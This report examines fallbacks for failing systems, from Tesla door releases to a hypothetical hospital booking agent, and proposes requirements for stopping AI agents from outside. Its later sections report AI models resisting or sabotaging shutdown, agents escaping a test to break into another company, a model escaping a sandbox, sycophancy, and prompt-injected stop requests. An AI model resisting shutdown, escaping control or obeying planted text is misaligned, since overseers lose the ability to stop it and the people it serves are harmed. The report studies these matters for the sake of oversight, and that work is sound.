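The simplest way out is a door. Many recent electric cars have electrically released doors that passengers open by pressing a button. If a crash or a flat battery cuts the low-voltage supply, the button doesn't work and passengers need a mechanical release.

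In September 2025 the US regulator NHTSA began investigating about 174,000 Tesla Model Y cars from the 2021 model year. In a typical complaint, a parent got out, went to fetch a child from the back seat and found that the outside handles no longer worked. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), four of the nine people who complained had broken a window, and none mentioned a low-battery warning. The cars have manual releases inside, but a small child may be unable to reach or work them. To open a door from outside, an adult has to apply 12 volts from a separate power source to two points on the car. The number of reports had risen to 16 by late October, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25010-01* (2025). The agency does not seem to have published a result yet.

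*Tesla's electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules* (Kovac, 2026) describes a second case, in which a 2022 Model 3 caught fire after a head-on collision. The electronic controls failed and the owner could not find the manual release, so the owner climbed into the back and escaped through a rear window. The front doors have a manual release, an unlabelled lever in front of the window switches that is illustrated in the owner's manual, but the rear doors have none.

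NHTSA agreed that a hidden release could lead to deaths, but in July 2026 it declined to open a defect investigation. It had found only one such complaint among about 179,000 cars, from the owner who had asked for the investigation. The existing federal standard also does not cover the position or labelling of an emergency release. It deals with keeping doors shut in a crash so that nobody is thrown out, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026).

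Complaints are a poor measure of this danger because most owners never lose power, so they never learn that the lever is hard to find, and those who die in a fire cannot report the problem. Fortune (2025) reports that Bloomberg counted at least 15 deaths over ten years, in a dozen incidents in which occupants or rescuers could not open a Tesla's doors. The count is small for a fleet of millions, and it does not show how many of the 15 would have survived with a better release, since a crash can kill or stun people before they reach for the door.

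A better release may still be worth fitting, because it is cheap. If a clear label and an extra lever cost $5 per car, fitting them to two million cars would cost $10 million. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million, so the benefit would exceed the cost if the change saved a single life over the lifetime of those cars.

The United States may eventually require a "robust and obvious door egress system". NHTSA granted a separate petition and began considering a rule, which the petitioner wants to cover cars sold from 2030. A lawyer for a road safety group told Kovac that this date was unlikely because some vehicle safety rules have taken up to 15 years. A House committee advanced a bill in May 2026 that would force NHTSA to issue a rule on interior releases, but neither chamber had passed it by late July.

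China moved faster, approving a mandatory standard for car door handles, GB 48001, in January 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Every inside and outside handle must have its own mechanical release that works when the power or electronics fail, according to 第一财经's *明年1月1日起，多项汽车新国标要强制执行了* (2026). The standard also requires a hand space of at least 60 by 25 by 20 millimetres at the outside handle so that rescuers can grip it.

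The ban on purely electronic outside handles applies to new models, so China dealt with older cars through a recall. In August 2026, nine carmakers recalled about 4.3 million vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *China flexes its car-safety chops with huge recall of Tesla, other cars* (2026). *Tesla, Eight Other Carmakers Issue China's Largest NEV Recall Over Hidden Door-Handle* (Huang, 2026) explains that the interior releases were too close in colour to the surrounding trim. Tesla accounted for nearly 3 million of the cars. The companies agreed to attach clearer labels and issue a software update that lowers the windows in an emergency.

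The label is the more dependable of these two repairs. The software may lower the windows before the power fails, but it needs electricity and has to detect the emergency. The label works without either, though it doesn't help a passenger whose door has no release.

In October, Chinese regulators proposed further checks on unusual designs. Manufacturers would have to submit extra technical and test data on models already approved by 1 July 2027, according to Global Times' *China proposes tougher vehicle designing, testing rules* (2026). Potter adds in *China Could Fully Stop Production Of Cars With Hidden Door Handles* that the draft calls for physical controls for lights and wipers. In December, the industry ministry issued final rules on technologies that existing standards do not cover. The ministry can conditionally approve a vehicle that uses them, normally for no more than three years,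 and the manufacturer must report on the vehicle's performance every quarter.

These cases show fairly clearly what a usable exit needs. It has to work without power, because a crash may also cut the supply. People have to be able to find it in smoke or darkness, and without having read the owner's manual, which a taxi passenger will not have done. It must not depend on the system that failed. The person who needs it must also be able to operate it, which a toddler in a hot car cannot do.

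The same requirements apply in an office. If a hospital keeps its instructions for working without the agent in a folder that only the agent can search, staff may be unable to find them when the agent fails. A printed sheet beside the telephone would work better.

### Going back to an earlier model

For many AI customers, the quickest way to leave a model is to return to the one they used before. Fable 5's customers needed an alternative on 12 June 2026, three days after the model's launch, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, citing national security. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

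The programmer Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and it received its first error at 9:59 p.m. Eastern. Customers therefore had less than five hours between the order and the cut-off. The error message directed them to Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available. Access to Fable 5 began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

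This was a mild test because nobody had relied on Fable 5 for more than three days, and most customers could presumably go back to what they had used the week before. The same order a year later would have disrupted companies that had rebuilt their services around the model. The actual order also came without the usual notice, which under Anthropic's policy is at least 60 days before it retires a public model.

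Sometimes only the developer can restore an earlier version of an AI system. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter its users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed the update on 25 April and began to restore the previous version on 28 April, which took about another 24 hours. People who used the chatbot had to wait for OpenAI to do this, but businesses that connect their own software to a model can often specify a dated version, so they can test an update before they adopt it.

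Users also do not decide how long the old version remains available. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT immediately. It restored the model for paying users within days, after many of them protested, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice.

People may be unable to apply a correction if it has to arrive through the system that failed. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but a computer that kept crashing often could not download the correction. Technicians had to start many of the machines in a special mode and delete the file by hand, which took some organisations days.

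### Changing supplier

A second supplier helps most when only the first has failed. On 10 June 2025 a routine operating-system update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network. Roughly a third of ChatGPT requests failed at the peak, and the disruption lasted more than ten hours. Anyone with an account at another AI company could continue working there.

That would have worked less well five months later. On 18 November 2025, an oversized configuration file caused failures at Cloudflare, which relays traffic for a large share of the world's websites. Many people lost access to both ChatGPT and Claude, although competing companies run them. Cloudflare restored most traffic after about three hours.

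A backup can lose most of its benefit if it depends on the same service as the main system. Suppose each of two AI suppliers is unavailable 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons. Both are then down together 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If both also rely on a network company that is down 0.1% of the time, the hospital would have no supplier for nearly ten hours a year, almost all of it because of the network company. A third AI supplier behind the same network would barely help, but a staffed telephone line might.

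Governments can also be a common cause of failure, since an American order like the one in June could cover several American developers at once. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Such checks might let a developer cut off fewer people next time, but they would not help the foreign customers the order targets.

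A customer with several suppliers may lose one and find that the others lack spare capacity. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding tool Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models. Windsurf's chief executive complained of less than five days' notice. Windsurf kept running because it already supported models from several developers, but it ran short of Claude capacity, promoted Google's Gemini at a discount and told some customers to use their own Anthropic accounts.

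The hospital would also have to test the new model. If it has already run its saved messages through the second supplier's model, it can switch with some confidence. Otherwise it has to either interrupt the service or use an untested agent.

### Getting rid of a model that is built in

Some Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run the models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned in a report that American companies were adopting these models widely and that removing them later would take years. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the report's examples. The chairs call the trend a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract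 work and sensitive infrastructure.

Removing an AI system could take years, but this is a forecast, and nobody has yet timed a removal on that scale. It is plausible for a company that has retrained a model on its own data, written thousands of instructions to suit how it behaves, and built other products on it. That company would have to find every copy of the model, including those inside software it buys from others, and then repeat its tests.

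The nearest precedent is the removal of Huawei and ZTE equipment from American telephone networks. Congress ordered a replacement programme in March 2020 and provided $1.9 billion. The eventual cost estimate was about $5 billion, and Congress did not provide the missing $3 billion until December 2024. Software should be quicker to replace because workers don't have to climb towers, but AI systems may be harder to locate than the telephone companies' antennas were.

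The warning shows that protecting against the loss of a model can conflict with protecting against a dangerous one. A downloaded model is the best defence against a sudden withdrawal, since nobody can recall the copy. An order like the one Anthropic received would not have affected customers who ran one in June 2026. But if the model itself is dangerous, each company has to remove its own copies. A company can reduce the conflict by recording where it uses each model and by keeping its instructions and tests in a form that works with other models.

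### Getting the data back

A hospital that changes supplier or returns to manual work needs its records. An AI agent may have moved 200 appointments since the last backup, and staff who don't know about the changes will send patients to the wrong clinic. A plain list of bookings, saved every hour on a computer that the agent cannot alter, would solve most of this problem for very little money.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud services a right to take their data elsewhere. A supplier may require at most two months' notice, the move should normally take no more than 30 days, and the customer then has at least another 30 days to retrieve data. These terms suit a planned move but would not help the shift manager who needs the list at three in the morning.

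A customer may not be able to take everything it has built to another system. If the hospital has paid a developer to adjust a closed model to its clinics, the hospital can usually take the examples it supplied but not the adjusted model.

### Do people keep the skill to work unaided?

Manual operation depends on people who still know how to do the job. The most direct evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool to highlight possible growths. They compared colonoscopies from the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

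Before they had the tool, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. After it was introduced, when they worked without it, they did so in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Loss of skill is one possible reason, but the study was observational and did not randomly assign patients to the unaided group. With the AI tool switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Unless the tool made them worse, this suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The study is a good reason to measure doctors' unaided performance regularly, but it is weak evidence of how much skill they lose after three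 months with AI.

Pilots have long worked with automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft held up fairly well, though they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that computers usually did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed.

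If this carries over to offices, the hospital's clerks will remember how to type a booking, but they may forget which scans require the patient to fast, or fail to notice that two referrals contradict each other. An exercise that tests only whether staff can open the old booking screen would not reveal these problems.

New staff, by contrast, may never learn the job. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the developers with AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster. Within that group, developers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who let it write the code. The experiment covered only a single session of initial learning, so it does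 not show how much skill people lose over years.

The obvious remedy is for staff to practice working without the system. Since 2013, the US aviation regulator has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. Each week, the hospital's staff could answer a different clinic's messages without the agent and check the results. The hospital would lose some of the agent's savings, but it would learn how well its staff perform before it has to rely on them.

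### People who never chose the system

A patient whose scan the agent has cancelled cannot restore an earlier model or change supplier, and needs a person with the authority to review the case and put it right. European data protection law provides for this in some cases. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that computers make alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows such decisions on the basis of a contract or consent, people can demand human intervention. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can count as such a decision if lenders draw strongly on it.

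People struggle to use such a right if they do not know that software made the decision, or if they lack the evidence to challenge it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple arithmetic and no AI, shows the second problem. It spread people's annual income evenly over the year, inferred that many had claimed too much in welfare, and left them to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips several years old. Although people could appeal throughout, the government had to promise refunds of about A$721 million on 470,000 debts in 2020 because the calculation had no proper legal basis.

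Recourse also takes time that a patient may not have. If the cancelled scan would have found a tumour, a successful complaint six weeks later is of little help. For urgent decisions, a phone number that a person answers may be more useful than a right of appeal.

### Two rules that assume failure

Financial regulators in Europe have gone furthest in requiring firms to prepare for the loss of a system, whatever the cause. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers and most other financial firms. If an outside technology service supports a critical or important function, the firm must have an exit strategy for it. Article 28 requires the firm to:

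- plan for the supplier's failure, a decline in quality and the end of the contract;
- identify alternatives and work out how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house;
- document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically;
- have contingency measures that keep the business running in the meantime.

The contract must also oblige the supplier to continue the service during a transition period. That clause would help if the supplier lost interest or raised its prices. It would not have kept Fable 5 running in June 2026, because a contract cannot override a government order.

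Under British rules that took effect in March 2022, banks and insurers must identify their important business services, such as letting customers make payments. For each service, they must set an impact tolerance, which is the greatest disruption they could tolerate, measured in time and, where useful, in other ways. Since 31 March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within these tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios. The regulators assume that disruption will happen, so a firm cannot comply by claiming that its system is too reliable to fail.

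These financial rules do not cover hospitals, but a hospital could easily use the same method. It might decide that no message about symptoms may wait more than two hours and no routine booking more than three days. The first limit would take little staff time, since someone could skim the inbox in about 14 minutes every two hours, day and night. The second would take much more, with about three and a half clerks needed to handle the other 475 messages a day. Without those clerks, the backlog would exceed three days before the end of the first week. The hospital could find the clerks, accept a longer delay or ask patients to telephone only about appointments in the coming week.

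DORA defines technology services broadly enough to cover a hosted AI model, so a bank that relies on one for a critical function needs an exit strategy. This duty falls on the bank and affects the developer mainly through the contract. European authorities can also directly supervise suppliers they designate as critical. Their first list, from November 2025, names 19 companies. It includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, through which many customers reach AI models, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

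In Britain, too, a bank remains responsible for services it buys from outside suppliers. Since January 2025, a separate regime has allowed the Treasury to designate critical suppliers. A year later the Treasury had designated none, and the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged it to designate the AI and cloud companies that the financial sector depends on.

The main objection to such rules is cost, since keeping four clerks idle in case the agent fails would probably use up whatever the agent saves. But neither rule requires a full duplicate of every service. A firm can meet a tolerance with a reduced service, borrowed staff or a simpler tool, and DORA scales some duties to the firm's size and risk. The expense is harder to justify for a small firm with little bargaining power, which may be unable to persuade a large developer to change its standard contract.

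The more serious difficulty is whether firms could carry out their exit plans. DORA requires them to be able to leave a supplier without disrupting their business, but for a deeply embedded model that may take months. Only a few companies develop frontier models. If 200 banks all name the same one as their second supplier, each plan may pass its own test, but the supplier could not take on 200 new customers overnight. Windsurf had trouble finding capacity even when it was the only company looking for it. Individual banks cannot solve this by writing better plans. Someone would have to add up the capacity needed under all the plans and compare it with the spare capacity available, which a supervisor could do but an individual bank could not.

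British firms also set their own tolerances, though their supervisors can challenge them. A bank that expects to be offline for two days has a reason to decide that two days is tolerable. Its customers, who may need to pay rent on the first day, have no say in that decision.

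## Which fallbacks survive scrutiny, and what should be required?

A bank that sets its own tolerance for disruption usually also judges whether its fallback is good enough. The accidents and outages described so far suggest six questions that would make that judgement stricter. No regulator uses them as a single test, and combining them is this report's inference.

- Is the fallback independent of the system? If both rely on the same software, data, power or network, one event can disable both. The emergency centre near Fukushima became unusable because planners had not adequately considered radioactive contamination, according to the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations' *Final Report on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations* (2012).
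- Does it work without a correct diagnosis? In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped them without knowing where they came from, and OpenAI took four more days to trace the attack to its own agents, as the legal scholar Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop*.
- Can it cope if everyone needs it at once? San Francisco's power cut overwhelmed Waymo's remote assistants, who had managed well on ordinary days.
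- Does it end in a tolerable state? A halted agent may leave a patient with the old scan cancelled and no new date.
- Has anyone exercised it under realistic conditions? Perez describes a man who became trapped at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and later died. For more than 20 minutes riders walked past, and none of them pressed the marked stop button.
- Can its size be set without relying on the assurance claim? If a hospital bases its number of backup staff on the vendor's error rate, a mistake in that rate also leaves it short of staff.

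The table applies these questions to eight fallbacks. The answers are judgements about a typical installation, and a particular hospital's may differ.

| Fallback | Independent of the AI? | Works without a diagnosis? | Copes with simultaneous demand? | Ends in a tolerable state? | Can staff exercise it realistically? | Can its size ignore the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human monitoring | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
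| Stop command the AI carries out | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| External withdrawal of credentials or computing power | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Simple verified guard | Yes, with its own data | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on permissions and rate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Return to an earlier version | Partly | Partly | Usually | Partly | Yes | Yes |
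| Second AI model | Partly | Partly | Doubtful | Partly | Partly | Rarely |
| Maintained manual alternative | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the eight fallbacks is sufficient alone, but three complement each other well. A rate limit keeps the damage small while people react, withdrawing the agent's credentials ends its activity, and the manual alternative keeps the service going.

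Human monitoring does poorly because the monitor has to notice a rare error among thousands of correct actions. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, and in about 80% of them nobody and nothing had stopped the system. That figure probably makes monitoring look worse than it is, because a failure that someone stops in time may never reach an incident database.

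Rolling back to an earlier version helps if an update caused the problem. It does not fix a flaw that both versions share or restore the bookings that the newer version changed.

### Why the stop should sit outside the agent

A developer can train an agent to stop when told to, but that control depends on the component that may be failing. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by asking them to stop partway through recorded programming tasks. The models could check a digital signature to confirm the request was genuine. On one set of tasks, they carried on, postponed or refused in 3.6% of cases overall, and the worst model, Qwen 3.8 27B, did so in 11.7%. Some continued even after the check had confirmed the request.

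When the researchers removed the signature check, Qwen's figure rose to 47.5% and Claude Fable 5's rose from zero to 23%. Much of the increase may be reasonable caution about an unverified message, but that doesn't help a shift manager who needs the agent to stop.

Perez points out that a model only produces output. The hospital's agent needs ordinary software with a login to the booking system to cancel a scan, so revoking that login stops the cancellations whatever the model outputs next.

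Even this kind of stop is incomplete. Perez lists six places to interrupt an agent, from the model to the power supply, and each leaves something unfinished. If the developer switches off the model, other software may still carry out instructions the model has already issued. If the hospital blocks one tool, the agent's program may find another route. No stop can recall a message a patient has already read. The hospital should therefore revoke the login first, then shut down the program, then check for actions still waiting in a queue. Starting with the login is also best because the hospital controls it and revoking it affects no other customer.

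### Simple guards around a complex system

A guard is a separate mechanism that checks what a system is about to do and blocks or replaces dangerous actions. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that nobody understands AI components well enough to assure them to the level critical systems need. They would put little trust in the AI and surround it with simpler parts that engineers can analyse thoroughly.

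Their clearest example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a given block of airspace. A conventional navigation system tracks its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the aircraft strays. Neither uses AI, so they work the same way whether the AI has misread a cloud or been tampered with.

Guards are much weaker when they rely on the AI's perception. A guard in a self-driving car can use basic physics to check whether a planned manoeuvre would hit anything, but if the AI has failed to detect a pedestrian, the guard will approve a path that hits that person. Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight designs and label "assured" only those with a backup guard that does not depend on the AI's perception.

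Such a backup is often crude, and may brake hard for a cardboard box that the car could have driven over. Nuclear plants reduce this problem with three layers. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system corrects it when it moves towards danger, and a shutdown system guarantees safety if both fail. The limitation system makes disruptive shutdowns rarer, but engineers do not rely on it to guarantee safety. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a car could likewise have an AI-based safety system between its main software and its emergency brake.

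These designs are mainly for vehicles and other machines, so applying them to the hospital's booking agent is an inference. A short program between the agent and the booking system could refuse any cancellation that does not include a new date. Patients who really want to cancel would go to a clerk. When the agent misread referral notes and cancelled needed scans, a failure no one had foreseen, the program would have blocked the cancellations without reading the notes.

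No comparably simple program can recognise an urgent message. A list of words will catch "chest pain" but miss a patient who writes that it feels as if someone is sitting on them. Understanding that sentence takes a person or another AI, so the hospital faces the same problem as in the case of the undetected pedestrian. A simple guard can therefore protect bookings much better than it can protect patients who report symptoms.

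In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby reported that none of the company or national safety frameworks they examined mentioned guards, diversity or defence in depth. The frameworks relied on weak tests and on adjusting the model, which Bloomfield and Rushby likened to a fox guarding the henhouse. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes separate monitoring and blocking measures, so the criticism is now partly out of date.

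### Does a second model fail separately?

A second company's model would catch nearly everything a hospital's first model misses if the two models' errors were unrelated.

In the 1980s some engineers had the same hope for ordinary software, and proposed having several teams write the same program independently and using the answer most of the programs gave. Knight and Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for how an anti-missile system should decide whether to launch. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases.

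Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Students at different universities had made the same subtle mistakes, such as forgetting that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero.

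Knight and Leveson's result concerned one application, and they wrote that multiple versions might still be useful, though less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The 48 programs that passed the first tests failed together in 429 cases, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Redundancy still helped, since majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

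Language models that answer questions show a similar pattern:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% for random guesses. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.
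- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. Together they carried about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model knew the answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one.
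- *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested groups of three models on medical questions. Many of the groups' high-risk errors were unanimous, so a hospital that treated agreement as a sign of safety would have let them through.

The effect on the hospital depends on how strongly the two models' errors are correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the standard formula

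chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation, which is zero for unrelated errors. In one of their comparisons, ρ averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families.

The hospital receives about 9,125 messages about symptoms a year. If each model overlooks 1% of them, the numbers are:

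| Arrangement | Urgent messages overlooked in a year |
|---|---|
| One model | 91 |
| Two models with unrelated errors | 1 |
| Two models from different families (ρ = 0.26) | 24 |
| Two models from the same family (ρ = 0.36) | 33 |

The correlations come from tests with true and false statements, on which the models erred far more than 1% of the time, so the last two rows show only the rough size of the effect. A second model would still be worth having because it would catch about two-thirds of what the first one misses. But the hospital would be badly wrong to expect one missed message a year and dismiss the nurse who rereads a sample.

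Gorbett and colleagues found that two models from different families accepted the same false statement almost as often as two from the same family (8.9% of false statements, compared with 9.8%). Differences in accuracy between individual models were often large enough to matter more. The hospital should therefore pick its second model by testing candidates on messages that the first one got wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also offers a measure, based only on the models' outputs, that predicted which of 38 models would fail together.

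*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that users need to remeasure independence after every update, and that a mix of models does not correct a faulty specification. If the hospital's instructions wrongly classify dizziness as routine, both models may follow them.

The points above apply when the first model makes errors. If it is offline and the second model only has to fill in for it, similar weaknesses in the two models matter much less.

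### Planning for the consequence

After the accident, the Japanese government's Fukushima Investigation Committee recommended preparing for any disaster that could do serious damage over a wide area, "regardless of its probability of occurrence". It wanted an institution to keep examining residual risks after the planned measures were in place. It also asked operators and regulators to look for weaknesses from the victims' standpoint, and told planners to allow for anything from thousands of evacuees to more than a hundred thousand.

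In design by consequence, the planner starts with the harm a failure could do and asks what would keep that harm tolerable. Cost-benefit reasoning instead multiplies the harm by its probability, so an error in the probability directly affects the decision.

Suppose the hospital's vendor says that the agent will scramble the booking system once in 1,000 years. Repairing the damage would cost $4 million, and a fallback that costs $20,000 a year would prevent half of that.

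| Yearly chance of failure | Value of the fallback per year | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (the vendor's claim) | $2,000 | Leave it out |
| 1 in 100 | $20,000 | Break even |
| 1 in 20 | $100,000 | Build it |

If the true figure is one in 20, relying on the vendor's claim leads to the wrong decision. Leaving out a necessary fallback costs $80,000 a year on average, while building an unnecessary one wastes $18,000 a year.

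To make a sound decision, the hospital only needs to find out whether the true rate is safely below one in 100. By the zero-failure formula, showing that with 95% confidence would take 300 years of operation without such a failure, for example three years at each of 100 similar hospitals. A product launched last spring has no such record. The fallback is worth its price if the hospital thinks there is at least a 19% chance that the true rate is one in 20 and otherwise believes the vendor.

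Kondo pointed out to the same inquiry that design by consequence also has a weakness, because someone can always imagine a worse disaster. An AI agent's permissions partly address this by limiting what it can do. An agent that can only read messages and change bookings might cancel every appointment, reveal what patients wrote or overlook an emergency, but it cannot release a drug. The hospital can list the worst results of that access, and shorten the list by removing permissions. A flaw in the software that enforces the permissions would make the list incomplete, so that software needs testing too.

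Probability remains useful for deciding how much to spend. The Investigation Committee recommended probabilistic assessment as one way to check whether measures against severe accidents would work. A sensible approach is to decide whether a fallback is required based on the consequences of failure, then use probability and cost to decide how elaborate it should be.

### Draft requirements

The eight requirements below are inferred from evidence on cars, reactors, trading systems and AI models, and no law or standard contains them as a set. Perez proposes legal versions of several, including a delay before irreversible actions take effect, records that the agent cannot reach, and a minimum level of service for hospitals, banks and utilities.

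| Requirement | At the hospital |
|---|---|
| List the worst results that the system's access allows, and provide a fallback for each severe one, whatever its claimed probability | The list includes mass cancellations, leaked messages and overlooked emergencies |
| Give someone on every shift the authority and the means to cut off the system without its cooperation and before anyone knows the cause | The shift manager can revoke the agent's login from any ward computer |
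| Limit what the system can do before people can react, and delay actions that nobody can undo | The agent can make 30 cancellations an hour, and each freed slot stays reserved for a day |
| Keep essential records where the system cannot alter them | A separate computer saves the bookings every hour and logs each change |
| Maintain a minimum service that uses no AI | Staff read messages about symptoms within two hours and handle routine bookings within three days |
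| Exercise the fallbacks at realistic scale, sometimes without warning | Twice a year, once at night, staff lose both AI models and the main network |
| Test whether each backup shares the main system's weaknesses, and repeat the test after updates | The second model answers the messages that the first got wrong |
| Decide in advance who may restart the system or remove a fallback, and on what evidence | The medical director decides, after hearing from someone who does not work for the vendor |

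A delay can make a mistake reversible, as with the reserved slots. If the agent wrongly cancels a scan on Monday morning, a clerk who notices by the evening can restore it, because nobody else has taken the slot. The delay also leaves a few slots unused when patients cancel at short notice, so the hospital might shorten it for next-day appointments.

The restart rule addresses a gap in the law. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully specifies when it may resume. Without a rule, the people with the longest backlog will press for an early restart, and the agent may repeat the failure before anyone understands it.

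These requirements fall mostly on the hospital, because it knows what its patients can tolerate. The developer would have to supply what the hospital cannot provide for itself, such as notice of updates, access to an earlier version and prompt warning of failures elsewhere.

### Objections

Cost is the most obvious objection, and it applies most strongly to the manual service. But the hospital doesn't have to employ the extra clerks all year. It could train 12 people from other departments for four hours every quarter, which takes 192 hours a year, or about 2% of the staff time that the agent saves. Their own departments would be short-staffed during an outage, and the hospital couldn't sustain the arrangement through a long one. A small clinic with no staff to spare might do better to give the agent fewer permissions.

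Fallbacks also stop systems that are working properly. If the shift manager halts the agent for 20 minutes by mistake, about seven messages wait a little longer, so the hospital can tolerate many false alarms for each real failure it catches. A robotaxi company can tolerate far fewer because its halted cars can block a street. Both could borrow from the nuclear plants' three layers and restrict the system before shutting it down. The hospital could first suspend cancellations while the agent continues to answer questions.

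An attacker may trigger the stop to disrupt the system. Biyani and colleagues hid a stop request in files that the models read during a task. The correct response was to ignore it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had obeyed nearly all the genuine requests, stopped in 26 of 32 cases. Fable 5 stopped in only one, but it had disobeyed far more of the genuine requests when it could not verify them. Perez describes an agent that deleted its own files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had copied the owner's display name.

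Moving the stop outside the agent removes most of this problem, since text in a patient's message cannot revoke a login. Someone could still steal the manager's password, and a stricter login check might keep out a legitimate manager at three in the morning. The hospital can require stricter checks for stops that would do more harm if misused. For example, it might let any member of staff suspend cancellations for 15 minutes, with an alert to the manager, but require the manager's credentials for a full halt. Attackers could also use up the hourly cap with false requests, so staff need a way to make urgent changes themselves.

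A good fallback may tempt the developer to put less work into the main system, as Uber's reliance on its operator in Tempe suggests. One way to resist this is to test the AI with the fallback switched off, at least on saved messages, and to count every catch as a failure of the main system. If the booking guard blocks 12 wrong cancellations in a month, the developer should see 12 failures, even though no patient noticed. The hospital should keep the count, because a developer judged by it would have a reason to prefer a less sensitive guard.

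The hardest objection is that a sufficiently capable system could defeat any fallback. The evidence that current models resist being shut down is mixed. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replies that most of the results for the study's other models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. We can't infer much about future models from either reading. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5.2 sometimes escaped from a weak sandbox unnoticed, which is a reason not to assume that outside controls will always hold.

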